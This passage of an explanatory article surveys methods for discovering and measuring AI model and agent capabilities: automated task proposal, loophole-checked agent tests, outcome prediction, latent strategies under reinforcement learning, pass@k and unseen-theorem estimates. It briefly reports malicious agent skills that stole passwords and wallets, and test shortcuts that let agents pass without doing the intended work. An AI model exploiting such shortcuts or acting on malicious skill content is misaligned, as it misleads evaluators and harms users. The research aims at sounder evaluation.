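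A skill's description may be false. Jiang and colleagues report that nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace for agents and stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Badhe and colleagues note that a skill can be only partly verified before it is used.

### Models that test other models

Finding out what an agent can do beyond its library means giving it tasks, and a language model can invent them. The program in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* repeats a cycle:

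1. One model, the proposer, reads about earlier tasks in an archive, which starts with a few trivial ones.
2. It writes a new kind of task as computer code, with instructions and a scoring rule, and may revise it several times.
3. GPT-4o compares the proposal with the five most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new".
4. The model under test attempts the task five times. It passes if it succeeds in at least 60 per cent of attempts.
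5. The task enters the archive, whether the model passed or failed.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o proposed the tasks and was also the model tested on them. After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new tasks, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, music and legal drafting. People judged that 92.2 per cent of the tasks they saw were clear and valid.

The automatic scores mostly agreed with people's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of a possible 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of automatically scored successes that people also accepted and the share of successes accepted by people that were also scored as successes automatically. Agreement was worse on very difficult tasks. People judged answers much more harshly as tasks got harder, but the automatic success rate hardly changed, so the automatic scores probably overstate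 the most impressive abilities. GPT-4o's perfect score on legal drafting may partly reflect lenient automatic scoring.

At the end of the run, about 20 per cent of proposals were still new, only a little below the average of 27 per cent for the whole run. If the rate stayed at 20 per cent, another 1,000 rounds would add about 200 tasks. The archive is therefore far from a complete list of what GPT-4o can do, or even of the tasks this proposer would generate.

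A new task does not necessarily reveal a new ability, though. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed tasks for the same GPT-4o, the archive grew to 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. The model under test had not changed, so the extra groups came from which tasks Sonnet proposed. Several of them concern "quantum-inspired" music, language or storytelling, and it is doubtful that each reflects a separate ability.

Proposers can also set tasks whose answers the other model has memorised. One highlighted success is a supposedly novel variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five neighbours, but the clues in the paper's appendix match those of the "zebra puzzle" of 1962. GPT-4o may have remembered the answer, as Kevin might have memorised the labels on the vases.

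Newer systems are designed to choose and check their tests more carefully. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), a language model divides mathematics into 78 capabilities and writes over 8,500 tasks to test them. The system learns to predict a model's score on each capability from its description, then tests the capabilities that should be most informative. This reduces the amount of testing, but it relies on capabilities with similar descriptions having similar scores.

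### Tests with loopholes

*ProbeLLM* (2026) warns that an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer can be mistaken for a failure of the model. Testing an agent is harder because each test also needs a working environment. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires every test to come with a reference solution that passes, and checks that doing nothing fails. A separate model then looks for loopholes.

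In 1,451 rounds of building tests, the basic checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault, which appeared in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that would let an agent pass without doing the intended work. A tester who relied on the basic checks alone could easily credit agents with abilities they lack.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of language models and harnesses, the software that manages an agent's steps. They collected 1,244 failures and sorted them into groups with similar causes. The number of groups depended heavily on the sorting rule. On a subset of 961 failures, the full method gave 505 groups. Without its rule for keeping dissimilar failures apart, the method gave 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures.

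The researchers also checked whether failures came from the agent or from a particular task. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but stops without saving its report. A "sibling" task might ask it to query a database and save the result in a different format. If the agent again stops without saving, the failure is more likely to be a habit of the agent than a result of the particular task.

| Result for 119 suspected causes of failure | Share |
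|---|---|
| The error recurred in none of the sibling tasks | 40.3% |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 21.8% |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 16.8% |
| The program tested fewer than three siblings | 21.0% |

Most of the fully tested explanations therefore did not describe a consistent habit. Explanations of successes probably have the same problem. An agent that saves one report correctly may fail when the file format changes, so a list of capabilities would be more reliable if each entry had passed its own sibling tests.

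### Predicting how a run will end

Recordings of an agent's runs can contain a good deal of information about whether it succeeds. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) recorded three models doing tasks in customer service, software function calls and medical diagnosis, with 50 runs of each task. They turned each action and environment response into a list of numbers, then trained simple classifiers on some runs of a task to predict how other runs of the same task would end.

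The predictions were measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across the nine model-benchmark pairs, the best simple classifier scored between 0.77 and 0.95.

The researchers' own system, Precog-RM, learns from many tasks and then needs only a few labelled runs of a new task. Given two successful and two failed runs, it matched or beat the best simple classifier given eight of each. It can also judge unfinished runs, and Gill and colleagues used it to end runs early during reinforcement learning. This cut training computation by up to 47.3 per cent, with little change in the agent's success rate.

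These results apply only to tasks with mixed outcomes, because the researchers discarded any task that a model always passed or always failed in ten trial runs. The predictions can separate good runs from bad ones when an agent sometimes succeeds, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent that always fails a task lacks the ability or keeps taking the wrong approach.

### Strategies a model seldom uses

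Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, studied this problem in mathematics. They took Qwen2.5 language models and clustered the internal activity that accompanied their solutions. Inspection of the clusters suggested seven strategies. The researchers then tested whether they could call up each strategy, either by showing the model examples or by describing the strategy in words. Five of the seven passed:

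- breaking a problem into steps
- setting up equations
- applying a known formula
- working backwards from the answer
- changing a condition to see what would follow

Written instructions had 88 per cent of the effect of full examples, while placebo instructions that named no strategy had almost no effect. Unlike most behaviour clusters, these five strategies can therefore be produced by asking for them.

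When left to choose, a model usually favoured one strategy for a given problem. If its first attempts all failed, switching to the best alternative solved more problems than making the same number of attempts with the favoured strategy. Some of that advantage may be luck, since the researchers identified the best of the four alternatives from its results. But the finding supports their view that a model can fail repeatedly because it chose a poor strategy rather than because it lacks the ability.

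Cui and colleagues then tracked the strategies through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. An instruction can lose its effect during this training for two very different reasons: the model may have started using the strategy without being told, or it may have stopped responding to the instruction. The researchers distinguish these cases by calculating

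$$\iota_t = \frac{P_t(\text{unprompted}) - P_0(\text{unprompted})}{P_0(\text{prompted}) - P_0(\text{unprompted})},$$

where $P_t$ is the share of solutions at training step $t$ that show the strategy, and $P_0$ is the share before training. Suppose a model works backwards in 10 per cent of its solutions, or 50 per cent when told to. If it does so in 40 per cent without being told after training, $\iota_t$ is 0.75, so the model has absorbed most of the strategy. If the unprompted share is still 10 per cent and the instruction no longer makes any difference, $\iota_t$ is 0 and the model has lost access to the strategy. Both things happened during ordinary training.

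The standard training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails. Cui and colleagues' method, PSRA, prompts the model to try particular strategies in some attempts, then trains it to use the successful ones without the prompt. On problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, the model solved 26 per cent after training with PSRA and 17 per cent after training with GRPO. With a version of PSRA that used five generic strategies, such as "make a plan", it solved 19 per cent.

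A model that fails a problem 16 times may still be able to solve it. With a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, it would fail all 16 about 44 per cent of the time. The experiments also cover only one family of models, with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers measure this kind of occasional success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. If a model made $n$ attempts and $c$ succeeded, the standard estimate is

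$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include no success. A benchmark's pass@k is the average pass@k of its problems.

A model that looks very weak by pass@1 can look fairly capable by pass@50. If a model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts, its pass@1 is 2 per cent. The chance that a random sample of $k = 50$ of those attempts misses both successes is $(50 \times 49)/(100 \times 99)$, or about 25 per cent, so its pass@50 is about 75 per cent.

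When $k$ is large, a model can score well by luck. On a question with four options, a random guesser has a 99 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Guessing is harder on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a program that picked numbers at random, much as UNIFORM picks words, would still have a pass@256 of about 23 per cent. Standard scoring checks only the answer. Checking the reasoning too would expose many lucky guesses.

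### Does reinforcement learning add capabilities?

Reinforcement learning can create abilities from scratch, as when KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Researchers disagree about what it adds to a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, known as the base model. It may teach the base model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally.

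Yue and colleagues provided much of the support for the second view in 2025, when they found that base models catch up with their trained versions as $k$ grows. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, reports that training a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters raised its pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. That fall would be a single problem in a set of 30, so on its own it is weak evidence of a narrower range. Luck may also contribute, because a base model that gives more varied answers has more chances to hit the right one by accident.

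Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact choices that make a trained model better. They ran a 4-billion-parameter base model alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models' top choices for the next word (or part of a word) differed, the researchers used the trained model's. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions.

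| How the solution was written | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, with the base model's own preferred word wherever the two models differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed choices recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from training, and the opening word alone recovered 35 per cent. At $k = 256$, the mixed system solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. It appears to combine most of the trained model's accuracy with some of the base model's variety.

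The base model wrote 96 per cent of each solution, but knowing what to write in the remaining 4 per cent may be a large part of the ability, because the base model's own preferred words at the same kinds of position gave a much smaller improvement. Similarly, a weak chess player who gets advice on three critical moves may owe the win to that advice, despite playing the rest of the game unaided.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its original range. It accepts that standard training often fails to do so, because the model never earns a reward on the problems that most require new reasoning. A curriculum orders training problems so that the model can earn rewards on easier ones before it reaches the hardest. Under the paper's proposed test, a model's range has grown if the trained model can solve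 problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. The test still needs many attempts and a check for lucky answers, since a base model might have solved a problem on its next try.

PSRA's results are compatible with both views. Its lead over GRPO generally widened as $k$ rose towards 128, so the training method affects how many problems a model can solve. But Cui and colleagues attribute the gains to strategies the base model already had. Their experiments, those of Zhang and colleagues and those in *What Broke & Why* all used small models, and much larger models might behave differently.

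The disagreement is partly about what counts as a capability. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success in some suitable conditions, and one success in 256 attempts is not reliable. If no prompt makes the base model do better, training that raises its success rate to one in two has added a capability, even if the problem already counted as one the model could solve. But if telling the base model to work backwards already produced reliable success, the training only removed the need for the instruction.

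What an agent can do also depends on the system around the model. In a field where a program can check answers, a user can run 256 attempts and keep one that passes. The model and the checker together may then be reliable at something that the model alone rarely gets right. Without a checker, the user has no good way to choose among the 256 answers.

### Theorems a model has not named

Repeated sampling can also give an estimate of what a model has not yet produced. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to list 20 mathematical theorems, and repeated the request up to 30,000 times. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then used a version of the Good–Turing method to estimate how many more theorems would appear if they collected 100 times as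 many answers.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share already named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

The correction changes the ranking. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total.

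The estimate is a weighted sum of $n_1$, the number of theorems that appeared exactly once, $n_2$, the number that appeared twice, and so on:

$$\hat N_{\text{unseen}} = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s n_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s\, P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \geq s\right).$$

Here $t = 100$ is how far ahead the estimate extrapolates, $k$ is the number of counts it uses, and Bin is a binomial random variable. With $k = 6$, each theorem that appeared once adds about 5.8 to the estimate, each that appeared twice subtracts about 14.3, and each that appeared three times adds about 19. A few rare theorems can therefore change the estimate considerably. Li and colleagues chose $k$ from 6, 8 and 10 by which worked best on held-out data.

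The method assumes that each theorem turns up independently and at a constant rate. Real answers probably break this assumption, because a model that has just listed one theorem about triangles may be more likely to list another, and it will usually avoid repeating itself within a list. The method also counts a theorem as known if the model produces its name, even though the model may be unable to state the theorem correctly or use it in a proof.

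The totals also depend on the request. The estimate of 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably reflects how often it repeated familiar answers, and is unlikely to be the full number it could name. Asking for theorems in topology, or for ones named after Hungarian mathematicians, might produce many that the general request almost never would.
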